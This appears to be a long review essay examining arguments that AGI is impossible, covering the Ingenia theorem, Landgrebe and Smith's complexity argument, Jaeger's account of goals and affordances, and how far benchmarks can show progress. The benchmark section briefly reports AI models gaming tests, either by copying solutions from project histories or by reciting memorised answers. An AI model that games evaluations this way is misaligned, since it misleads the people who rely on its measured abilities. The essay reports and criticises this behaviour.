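This requirement is very weak. If there are eight possible behaviours and a person might show two of them, a random choice is human-like 25% of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*<sup>2</sup>, the program needs to reach only 25.01%. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, because it only needs to produce a good enough program with some probability *δ*(*n*), which can shrink with *n* as gradually as the margin does.

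### The proof

The hard problem at the other end of the reduction has nothing to do with people. In Perfect-vs-Chance, one can draw examples that each consist of a string of *n* bits and a label, which is 0 or 1. One of two things is true, and the task is to find out which:

- Some efficient program of length at most *k* predicts the label correctly every time.
- No program of length at most *k*, however slow, predicts the label noticeably better than a coin flip. The permitted edge is 1/2<sup>*n*<sup>1−*δ*</sup></sup>, where *δ* is now a constant between 0 and 1. For strings of 1,000 bits and *δ* = 1/2, that is about one in three billion.

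These cases can be hard to tell apart, because a rule can produce labels that seem random to anyone who does not know it, much as good encryption does. A 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that the problem is intractable.

The reduction then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method *M* solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance problem. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
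3. Run *M* on the examples many times, which yields many candidate programs.
4. Test every candidate on fresh examples and keep the most accurate one.
5. If it clearly beats a coin flip, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run of *M* has a fair chance of finding a program that beats a coin flip, so enough runs will almost certainly find one. If no program beats a coin flip, the best candidate will fail the test. The procedure therefore gives the right answer with high probability, and every step is fast. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so *M* cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem.

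They conclude that the time and data needed to learn human-like behaviour become astronomical as situations approach real-world complexity. They say any AI that engineers produce in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may seem human but will go wrong in a vast number of situations. They argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help. If engineers could quickly learn the parts and quickly join them, they would have a fast method for learning the whole, which the theorem rules out.

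Two of the authors, van Rooij and Guest, went further in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writing that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would be close to a principled limit on learning that behaviour from examples, because better data and faster computers would make little difference.

### Guerzhoy's objection

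Guerzhoy (2024) objects in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the letter *D* stands for two different things. In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, *D* is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples efficiently. Human behaviour is one highly structured case. A person's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess, and the photographs people look at have regular patterns of edges, surfaces and objects.

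The reduction fails at its second step. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behaviour, but the proof applies it to arbitrary strings and labels. A method could learn well from human behaviour and still fail on arbitrary strings and labels. It would then not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

Requiring *M* to work for every distribution would close this gap, and the paper's appendix does include this requirement ("regardless of the distribution"). The theorem is then sound, but it is no longer about people. It states that no fast method can learn every rule a computer can carry out efficiently, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s.

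Guerzhoy also shows that the same reasoning would rule out learning tasks that are known to be learnable. The proof uses no facts about human beings, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "the correct labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, but neural networks have done it well since 2012. Because ImageNet might be a small problem that happens to be solvable in practice, Guerzhoy adds an example that is easy at any size. The proof would also make it intractable to learn to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

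His comparison with the satisfiability problem shows the error. The problem is to decide whether a logical formula can be made true by choosing "true" or "false" for each of its variables. It is NP-hard in general, but many particular formulas are easy. Suppose that a formula is a list of conditions with at most two parts each, such as "*a* or *b*" and "not *a* or *c*". If *a* is false, *b* must be true, and if *a* is true, *c* must be true. A program can follow these forced choices until it satisfies the conditions or meets a contradiction, which takes little time even for a very long list. Worst-case hardness is therefore not enough to show that a particular formula is hard, and one has to examine the formula itself. The Ingenia theorem is also a worst-case result.

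For the same reason, the result does not set a lower bound on how hard it is to build human-like AI. Van Rooij and colleagues argued that it must, because real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia. Perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's task easier, but having to cope with every possible distribution may make it much harder.

A language model that continues a person's sentence does far better than one that draws words at random from a dictionary. This is another difficulty for van Rooij and colleagues, who hold that today's AI does not meet even the theorem's standard of slightly better than chance. They could answer that continuing sentences is only a small part of human behaviour, and van Rooij and Guest do accept that AI may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks". But van Rooij and colleagues also apply the theorem to language as a whole, and the proof does not show how to tell which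 tasks are narrow enough to be exempt.

Guerzhoy does not claim that human-like AI is feasible. Human behaviour may or may not have a structure that makes it easy to learn, and neither side has proved which. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. That point does not depend on the theorem, because anyone who calls an outcome inevitable has to give reasons for it. Van Rooij and Guest's 2026 article repeats the intractability result without discussing Guerzhoy's objection.

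### What a repaired proof would need

A sound version of the argument would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, because nobody can prove a theorem about an undefined distribution. The definition would have to require more than that a computer can efficiently draw examples from the distribution, since the same is true of meaningless strings that no person would ever produce. Some efficiently produced data are believed to be unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly recover it. But nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything similar.

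One might look for such a case in human behaviour. People can follow step-by-step instructions, so a person with pen and paper could carry out an encryption procedure whose result no learning method could predict. Guerzhoy sees several problems with this. People can hold little in their heads, so they would write down intermediate steps, and a learner that saw those steps might find the task much easier. If the data left them out, the task would be unnatural. Another person couldn't predict a message scrambled with a secret random key either, so a machine's failure to do so is unsurprising. People may also carry out only procedures that are known or close to known ones, and a machine could probably learn these if its training data included code for them. Repairing the proof would require finding a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and worth learning.

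It would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, the assumptions that lead a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a machine has seen the bits 0, 1, 0 and must guess the next one. If every sequence is equally likely, the next bit is 0 half the time, so every strategy does equally well. Learning is possible only because real sequences are not all equally likely, and a method does well when its assumptions fit them. Convolutional neural networks, for example, look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, which suits photographs because an edge looks much the same wherever it is.

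To rule out human-like AI, one would have to show that no usable learning method makes assumptions that suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find such a method, but knows of no proof that they can't.

Children are a reason to doubt that such a proof exists. They learn to behave like people within a few years, so at least one kind of learner can do it. A defender of the theorem could reply that children have a head start that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce. But that head start is an inductive bias. Engineers might copy it from the brain or find a different one that works, and the theorem does not show how hard either would be.

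### Work that does not require imitation

Even if someone repaired the proof and showed that no machine could feasibly learn to behave like a person, machines might still do without people, because they can do many jobs without behaving as a person would. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who in 1983 distinguished two goals of AI: having computers do smart things so that people would not have to, and simulating people to find out how they work. These goals can conflict, since giving a calculator human-like mistakes would make it a better simulation but less useful. The Ingenia theorem concerns the second goal.

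The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a recent example, since it is correct whether or not a person would have taken the same steps. A machine that can test its results directly can also learn from its own successes and failures, without having to copy human examples.

Many jobs require some understanding of how people behave. A teacher has to notice when a pupil is confused, and a negotiator has to guess which offers the other side will accept. A sound theorem might set limits on how well machines could do this. But teachers and negotiators also misread people, and they don't need to reproduce the whole range of human behaviour to do their jobs. A proof that people are necessary would have to show that the particular predictions a job requires are intractable for machines and that people can make them.

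A sound version of the argument would make people necessary in psychological research, for example. Some researchers have proposed using AI systems in place of human participants in experiments. Van Rooij and colleagues object that this would replace the thing under study with a poor copy. If machines could never imitate people closely enough, psychologists would always need human participants, who wouldn't need any special skill.

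## The argument that intelligence is too complex to model

Van Rooij and colleagues gave their imaginary engineer perfect data about human behaviour. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no engineer could ever collect good enough data, because people and the world they live in are too irregular. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, with a second edition in 2025. In October 2026 they restated the argument and answered the main objections.

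By AGI they mean AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. Their argument that nobody will ever build it runs as follows:

1. A computer can only carry out algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. To give a computer human-level intelligence, engineers would need an adequate model of the system that produces human intelligence.
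3. That system is the human organism in its natural and social surroundings, and it is a complex system.
4. Nobody can construct an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that faster computers would not help, because we lack a model to run on them. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and apply their conclusion even to kinds of device not yet invented. If the argument works, it establishes a limit in principle.

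Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, quotes the book's technical definition of "adequate". A model is adequate if engineers can use it to build something that meets a given set of requirements. It may be approximate, as long as its errors don't affect whether those requirements are met.

### Seven properties of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with *logic systems*, whose behaviour engineers can predict from explicit equations. A nuclear reactor is a logic system while it runs normally, in their view, and becomes a complex system when it gets out of control. They list seven properties of complex systems:

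- *Evolutionary character*: parts come and go, and new kinds of part can appear.
- *Element-dependent interactions*: different kinds of part behave differently. The molecules in a cell have many different jobs, whereas gravity treats all planets alike.
- *Force overlay*: several of the basic forces of physics act at once.
- *Non-ergodicity*: averages do not reveal the path that the system will take.
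- *Drivenness*: energy from outside keeps the system from settling into equilibrium, as food does for an animal.
- *Context-dependence*: the boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing.
- *Chaos*: tiny differences at the start lead to large differences later.

One of these properties is enough to make a system complex, and living things have all seven.

Some of the seven properties make prediction difficult without making it useless. Three or more bodies moving under gravity can behave chaotically, and no general formula gives their exact paths. Yet Simon points out that NASA steered its DART spacecraft into an asteroid about seven million miles away and changed the asteroid's course. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the solar system is close enough to a logic system for such calculations. Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that some systems with all seven properties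 have no adequate model. For example, nobody can forecast whether it will be raining on a given street at 3 p.m. a month from now.

### Non-ergodicity and Peters's gamble

The formal part of the argument rests on the fourth property. A process is *ergodic* if its average over one long history equals its average over many parallel histories. Rolling a fair die is an example. One person who rolls it a million times will get an average very close to 3.5, and so will a million people who roll once each. In symbols, a process *X*(*t*) is ergodic in this sense if

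lim<sub>*T*→∞</sub> (1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*]

The left side is the average over one history as its length *T* grows without limit, and E[*X*] is the average over all possible histories. In a *non-ergodic process*, the two averages differ or the average over one history never converges.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player stakes everything on a coin toss in every round. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player gets about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

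For players who start with £100, the two figures soon diverge:

| Rounds | Average wealth | Wealth of the middle player |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | £110.25 | £90.00 |
| 10 | £162.89 | £59.05 |
| 100 | about £13,150 | about £0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players have more than they started with. A few extremely lucky players raise the average, so it is a poor guide to what an individual player can expect.

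The gamble also shows that a non-ergodic process can be modeled well, since the rules above describe it exactly. Someone who watched a few dozen rounds could work out the two multipliers and estimate their odds. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the ratio between their wealth in one round and the next is ergodic, like repeated rolls of a die.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and reply that the example does not generalise, because real complex systems lack recurrent patterns. But their argument then depends on that lack of patterns, which non-ergodicity alone does not establish.

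### From the gamble to training data

A learning program *f* adjusts itself to reduce its average error on *n* examples:

*R̂<sub>n</sub>*(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*), *y<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the program's answer to example *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the right answer, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. Users care about a different number, the expected error over all the cases that the program will meet:

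*R*(*f*) = E<sub>(*x*,*y*)~*D*</sub>[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)]

The first number reliably predicts the second only if the examples come from the same distribution *D* as the later cases. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition can never be met for human intelligence, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic and the future will always contain situations that the training distribution did not cover. Good results on the training data, and on tests drawn from the same source, would therefore not guarantee good results on later cases.

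Engineers call this problem *distribution shift*. For example, a program that learned to recognise pedestrians from daytime photographs may miss them at night. But distribution shift is different from non-ergodicity, and either can occur without the other. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, although its rules never change. Someone who learns the odds of a fair die and is then handed a loaded one faces distribution shift, even though rolling either die is an ergodic process.

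Even without a guarantee, the program may still succeed, because it may have learned something that holds in the new cases too. Landgrebe and Smith have argued that nobody could collect the data to train a machine for conversation, because after a few exchanges the possible conversations outnumber the stars. Addition poses the same difficulty. There are roughly 10<sup>100</sup> pairs of fifty-digit numbers, and no pupil or program could practise more than a tiny fraction of them. But a pupil or program that has learned to carry digits can add pairs it has never practised.

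People also have only the past to learn from. A person's upbringing and the evolution of the species both took place in the same changing world, and neither covered every situation the person will meet. If a limited sample of the past could never prepare a learner for the future, people would be unprepared too.

### Universal approximation and simulated brains

Some defenders of AGI appeal to the *universal approximation theorem*, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. It concerns neural networks with a single hidden layer, which compute functions of the form

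*g*(*x*) = *C* · σ(*Ax* + *b*)

The entries of *A*, *b* and *C* are adjustable numbers, and σ is a fixed continuous function that is not a polynomial. For any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error ε > 0, some network of this form stays within ε of *f* everywhere in the region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, some network can approximate it as closely as anyone likes.

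Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that such a network exists, not that training would find it. The theorem also applies to a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas living things face open and shifting conditions. They also doubt that intelligent behaviour is a stable function at all.

The point about training is correct, since the theorem offers no method for finding the numbers. The other two points are less convincing. A fixed function can describe a person who responds differently to the same question on different days, provided its input includes everything that has happened to the person so far. A human life is finite, so that input is bounded. The theorem therefore removes one possible obstacle to AGI, a lack of expressive power, but doesn't show that AGI is achievable.

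Another reply to Landgrebe and Smith comes from physics. According to the Church–Turing thesis of 1936, a simple idealised computer can calculate anything that a person could by following a fixed procedure. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed a stronger claim, now called the *Church–Turing–Deutsch principle*, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. For quantum systems, the computer would have to be a quantum computer. The brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle is true, a computer could in theory simulate it.

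Landgrebe and Smith answer that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that physics provides only incomplete models of nature. Even if the principle is true, the simulation would need the right equations, the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, and data on the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody could measure all that. They add that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history, and would not predict events in an open world.

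They do not claim that the mind is non-physical, or that a complex system would be uncomputable even with the equations and measurements. They write that simulation being possible in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability of relevant models".

This concession turns a limit on machines into a limit on the people who build them. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that the human mind can create the mathematics required. Such a limit would rule out AGI only if building an intelligent machine required modelling human intelligence first.

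Their point about a single history is also weaker than it seems, because a brain does not predict an open world either. An exact simulation of a brain would respond to new situations as the original person would, and they regard the ability to respond to new situations as intelligence.

An engineer would also not need to copy any particular brain. Simon compares brains with hurricanes. Nobody can predict exactly which houses a given hurricane will hit, but a computer can generate a realistic hurricane of the same general kind. He accepts that no model could be guaranteed to make every choice he would, but a program could still have the general abilities that make him intelligent, even if it used them in its own way. He notes that the drum machines of the 1980s could not reproduce a human drummer's fine timing, but people still made music with them.

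### Whether engineers need a model of what they build

*In Our Own Image* (2024), by Janna Hastings, introduces a collection of responses to the book in the journal *Cosmos + Taxis*. William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, distinguishes two meanings of "cannot" in his response, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). The word may mean that people know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems, or that no such method could exist.

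Landgrebe and Smith's argument needs the second meaning, but Rapaport thinks their evidence supports only the first. They offer no proof like the one for the halting problem. They argue that success would take a mathematical discovery more far-reaching than calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that such a discovery will never come. Rapaport answers that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either.

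He also thinks an imperfect model might be enough, because people vary in intelligence and an AGI would only have to fall within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith seemed to require more accuracy when they wrote in the book that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks in natural environments.

In their reply to the symposium, they denied that they were demanding perfection. They wrote that people have no idea how to reproduce, at any level of exactness, even a parrot's ability to handle a new situation while looking for food. They said the obstacle is permanent because human mathematics can describe only regularities, a limit that probably comes from human biology.

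If a model doesn't have to be perfect, the argument holds only if every approximation will be too poor. The book argues that the errors of an approximate model grow exponentially. That is a serious problem for a single long-range prediction that is never updated. But weather forecasters start again from new measurements every day, and a machine operating in the world could keep correcting itself in the same way.

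Engineers also build things they cannot fully model. Rapaport gives the example of the steam engine, whose turbulent flows still cannot be calculated exactly. Thomas Newcomen built a working one in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of how such engines turn heat into work. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that there is no mathematical model of how tyres slow a vehicle by friction, and that engineers need a way to test a machine, though the test may not be mathematical. Landgrebe has compared the design of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to alchemy, because its makers tried different arrangements until one worked.

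In much of AI development, engineers choose a network's structure and training procedure, then test the result to find out what it can do. The finished network is a mathematical function, so the first premise of the argument holds in that sense. But the function need not model the brain, and its makers need not be able to predict its answers, which makes the second premise the weakest part of the argument.

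Landgrebe and Smith defend that premise by saying that human intelligence depends on the whole organism, and that even a partial disturbance, such as intoxication, impairs it. This is good evidence about how human brains work, but a different system might reach similar abilities with different parts. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

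Intelligence might also emerge without anyone designing it. In *What is a machine?*, Schulz and Hastings agree with Landgrebe and Smith that nobody could engineer a complete emulation of the brain. But they imagine a civilisation of beings without organic chemistry who build tiny carbon-based machines that can copy themselves. Some drift to Earth and evolve over billions of years into human beings. They consider the story highly improbable, but use it to show that a line of artefacts could become intelligent through mutation and selection, even though no engineer had a model of the outcome.

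Landgrebe and Smith called this close to science fiction. They replied that a machine remains a machine because engineers build it from a model with a fixed space of possible states, so it cannot evolve as organisms do. Schulz and Hastings had argued that such a definition of "machine" is too narrow. If the word covers only things that behave as a model predicts, intelligent machines may well be impossible by definition. People could still create something intelligent that did not need them, and the definition would only prevent anyone from calling it a machine.

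### How people cope with new situations

Landgrebe and Smith take their definition of intelligence from the German philosopher Max Scheler. An animal or person behaves intelligently when it responds suitably to a new kind of situation, suddenly and without trial and error. In their 2026 essay they write that the human brain can do this "without any preparation", while a computer can handle only what its models cover.

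Simon calls one version of this contrast the Coping Argument. According to this argument, people cope in a world full of complex systems, but a computer could cope only by modelling those systems adequately, which is impossible, so the brain is not a computer. Simon objects that "cope" has two meanings here. People do not cope in the sense of controlling events as well as someone with adequate models could. They take both sunscreen and an umbrella because they cannot predict the weather, most investors fail to beat the stock market, and voters elect con men. People do get by with rules of thumb, but a computer might be able to cope in that sense too.

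A machine can deal with unpredictable conditions without modelling them. The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines has two heavy balls that swing outward as the engine speeds up, partly closing the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens again. The governor keeps the speed fairly steady without predicting changes in the load. Simon observes that the governor would count as a logic system by Landgrebe and Smith's own standards.

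They answered that the Coping Argument was Simon's and did not appear in their book, and agreed that it was flawed. They also rejected the idea that people are adapted to a particular environment, arguing that people can apply their intelligence to any subject at any place or time. But their claim about novelty still depends on some difference between people and trained systems, and people also bring experience to new situations. Someone visiting a particular airport for the first time has seen signs, queues and doors before. A person in a truly unfamiliar setting, such as a ship's engine room, may have to learn by trial and error too.

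The second edition of the book adds an argument about practical intelligence, which guides much of what people do without conscious thought. Landgrebe and Smith say that no training data for it could ever exist. Written records leave out most of what a carpenter's hands do, but a robot could gather its own data by handling wood, as apprentices do. The gap in the records therefore does not prove that such data is impossible to obtain.

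### What benchmarks can show

Many people believe in AGI because AI systems keep scoring higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Landgrebe and Smith argue that these scores are poor evidence for AGI, and some of their best examples come from the AI companies themselves.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. To solve one, a model has to change the project's code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. By early 2026 the best models solved about 80% of the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never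 mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions.

The audit also found *contamination*, which occurs when test problems or their answers get into a model's training data. Every model OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original solutions or exact details of the problem texts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of one task and its solution when given only the task's identification number. Contamination makes models look more capable than they are, which is the opposite of the effect of tests that reject correct answers.

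Landgrebe and Smith contrast these results with SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test designed to limit contamination, on which leading models solved only about 23% of the problems when it came out. They acknowledge that the greater difficulty explains part of the gap. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate on the public part of the test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

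The newer score is also hard to interpret. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, and it no longer recommends the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already stopped using the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

In other tests, people vote on which of two chatbot answers they prefer, but companies can privately try many versions of a model and publish only the winner. When one model grades another, the grader tends to favour longer answers. Landgrebe and Smith see these as cases of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

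They write that the failures of benchmarks do not vindicate their thesis. The thesis is about every possible machine, while a flawed test shows only that a particular score is unreliable. They also accept that models have kept improving on tests that resist contamination.

In a footnote, they describe language models as very effective in software engineering if people carefully review the output. That is a reason to keep programmers involved now, but the need for review is only a current limit unless the impossibility argument succeeds.

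### Tests with fresh problems

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that tests using constantly renewed, unpublished material will show that machines cannot cope with anything absent from their training data. The AI proofs of open mathematical problems already count against this prediction, since no training data contained those proofs. Researchers have also built tests specifically to measure how systems handle novelty.

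Chollet (2026) introduced one of these, ARC-AGI-3, in March. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. The games use no language or factual knowledge, only basic ideas that nearly everyone has. People could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

According to the test's documentation, as the forum user brianpeiris quotes it, ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed it. The human figure therefore does not mean that every person solved every game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported a controlled study with 458 participants, called people "our only proof point of general intelligence" and concluded that AGI had not arrived.

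At first the results fitted Landgrebe and Smith's view well. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The models often understood the immediate effect of a move but misunderstood the game as a whole. Three months after GPT-5.5, its successor GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called this result both scandalously bad and scandalously good.

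In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games outside the public set, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In that trial the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its reasoning between moves.

With that software and the model's highest effort setting, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead in number of moves for longer. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan. The 99.9% run was expensive, however, at about $19,000. The human players received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

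This is strong evidence against the claim that trained systems cannot cope with unfamiliar problems. It is weaker evidence about complex systems, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and Landgrebe and Smith would count them as logic systems. ARC Prize says the games lack the open-endedness of the real world and does not call Astra an AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, found the result impressive. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also wrote that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is and that he expected many failures on open-ended tasks.

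Forecasting comes closer to the conditions Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. Elections, wars and markets are products of complex systems, and a model's training data cannot contain the outcome of an event that has not happened yet. ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records of predicting such events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up. Neither group has mastered complex systems, though. On questions where forecasters could see a prediction-market price, no human or AI system has demonstrably done better than that price.

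## The argument that only living things can set their own goals

Living things act to stay alive without anyone telling them to, whereas AI systems mostly pursue goals that people gave them. Some biologists and philosophers think that software can never overcome this difference. If they are right, machines could have task autonomy but never goal autonomy, and people would always have to decide what the machines were for.

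Johannes Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology in Vienna, has developed this argument in the most detail. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023), published in a neuroscience journal in 2024, contrasts organisms with algorithms in three respects. An algorithm here is any procedure that a computer can carry out by exact rules, even if some steps involve chance, so the term covers all of today's AI. Jaeger also counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, so by his definition a machine that could do every job on request would still not be an AGI.

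### Self-making, embodiment and large worlds

An organism makes itself. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named this *autopoiesis*, the continual production by a living system of the parts that make it up. A single cell does it through three processes:

1. Metabolism turns nutrients into building blocks, such as amino acids, and joins these into long chains.
2. The chains fold into working proteins, but only if the acidity, salts and other conditions inside the cell are right.
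3. The cell's membrane maintains those conditions by letting some substances through and pumping others in or out.

Some of the folded proteins are enzymes that run the metabolism, and others are the pumps in the membrane. Each process therefore depends on the other two, and the cell makes all the parts that keep them going. The cell still needs food and energy from outside, and it falls apart if these processes stop.

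Jaeger argues that a cell has goals because it has to work to go on existing, which makes some things good for it and others bad. A bacterium that swims towards food is pursuing a goal of its own, even though it has no mind. A program does not have to work to persist. Its owner can delete it and reload it from a stored copy years later, and it will run as well as before. Its makers also choose its goal, even if that goal is as general as continuing a text.

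The second contrast is embodiment. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one computer can run many different programs. A robot's program controls a camera and an arm, but it did not produce them. In a cell, software and hardware are inseparable, because DNA encodes the enzymes that read and copy it.

Jaeger takes the third contrast from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a *small world*, such as a game of noughts and crosses, the rules define every possible situation in advance. Organisms live in a *large world*, where information is scarce and often misleading, and most problems are ill defined. A farmer whose goats keep dying has no complete list of possible causes. Jaeger argues that an algorithm always operates within the small world of its code, its formatted data and the computer it runs on, however vast that world is.

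This is a good account of how purposes could have arisen from chemistry, but it does not establish that only self-making systems can have them. People did not choose to feel hunger or fear but inherited these drives through evolution, and they picked up many other goals from parents and neighbours. Jaeger could answer that hunger serves the body that feels it, whereas a route planner gains nothing from finding a short route. But people also pursue goals that do little to keep them alive, such as composing operas, and some die for a cause. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice in nature as a benefit to offspring or relatives, and treats human suicide as a peculiar exception. If human goals can have so little to do with staying alive, it is not obvious why a system would have to keep itself alive to have goals.

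### Uses that nobody can list

An *affordance* is something that an object or a place allows a particular creature to do. Renaudo, Zech and colleagues (2022), in *Computational models of affordance for robotics*, give the example of a coffee mug, which lets a person drink, a rodent hide and an insect land. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base an argument against AGI on affordances:

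1. General intelligence includes finding new affordances, as when someone stops a leak in the ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use does not follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions from the categories and rules that its makers supplied.
4. An algorithm therefore cannot find a use that those categories and rules did not already contain.

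Their main example is an engine block, which can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers or store wine bottles in its cylinders. Its corners can also crack coconuts, but nobody could deduce this from its use as a paperweight.

A system can find new uses without a complete list of them, though it seems right that no such list exists. People and language models produce new English sentences all the time, even though nobody can list them all. In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a contributor similarly objected that systems that learn don't need a list of uses in advance and are known for reaching their goals in ways that nobody predicted.

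Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out that an engine block can crack coconuts if it had three facts: the block has hard, sharp corners, such corners break breakable objects, and coconuts are breakable. They do not count this as discovering a new use, because the answer was already implicit in those facts. But none of the three facts is about using engine blocks as nutcrackers. A person who had never seen it done would rely on much the same knowledge, so by this standard many human inventions would not be new either.

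A robot without this knowledge would have to experiment. Roli and colleagues imagine one that bumps into the engine block while moving at random. It cannot tell that "hard and sharp" will be useful and "move to the left" will not. If the solution takes several steps, the robot also gets no sign of progress until the coconut breaks. Engineers call this problem *sparse reward*, and it can make learning extremely slow. But knowledge from other tasks shortens the search, for machines as well as people.

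The paper compares such a search with mathematics. It quotes Andrew Wiles, who described his work on Fermat's Last Theorem as stumbling around dark rooms until he found each light switch. Roli and colleagues conclude that mathematical insight is not algorithmic. But in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026, Claude suggested how to adapt a step from an older proof when there was no obvious way to do so. Roli and colleagues could reply that the result was deducible all along, as they do about surprising moves by game-playing programs, but the same is true of every theorem that has a proof, including the one Wiles proved.

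Roboticists already work on machines that find affordances for themselves. Because engineers cannot anticipate everything in an open environment, *Building an Affordances Map With Interactive Perception* lets the robot explore and form its own representation of what it can do there. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* proposes a design that could recognise new uses for objects through experience, though the proposal alone does not show that the design works.

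Roli and Kauffman had themselves described a machine that acquires an unplanned affordance, in *Emergence of Organisms* (2020). A floor-sweeping robot hits an obstacle and dents its aluminium body. The dent happens to fit bumps in the floor near the charging sockets, which helps the robot reach the sockets faster, a use of a dent that nobody had listed. If the robot's software tracked which movements led to quick charging, it could learn to exploit the dent on purpose.

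Roli and colleagues respond to the general point about learning by saying that designers still decide what counts as success. They write that algorithms cannot want anything and so cannot find new affordances. The argument about uses therefore depends on the argument about goals, and it does not show that a system given a goal by its designers would fail to find new ways of reaching it.

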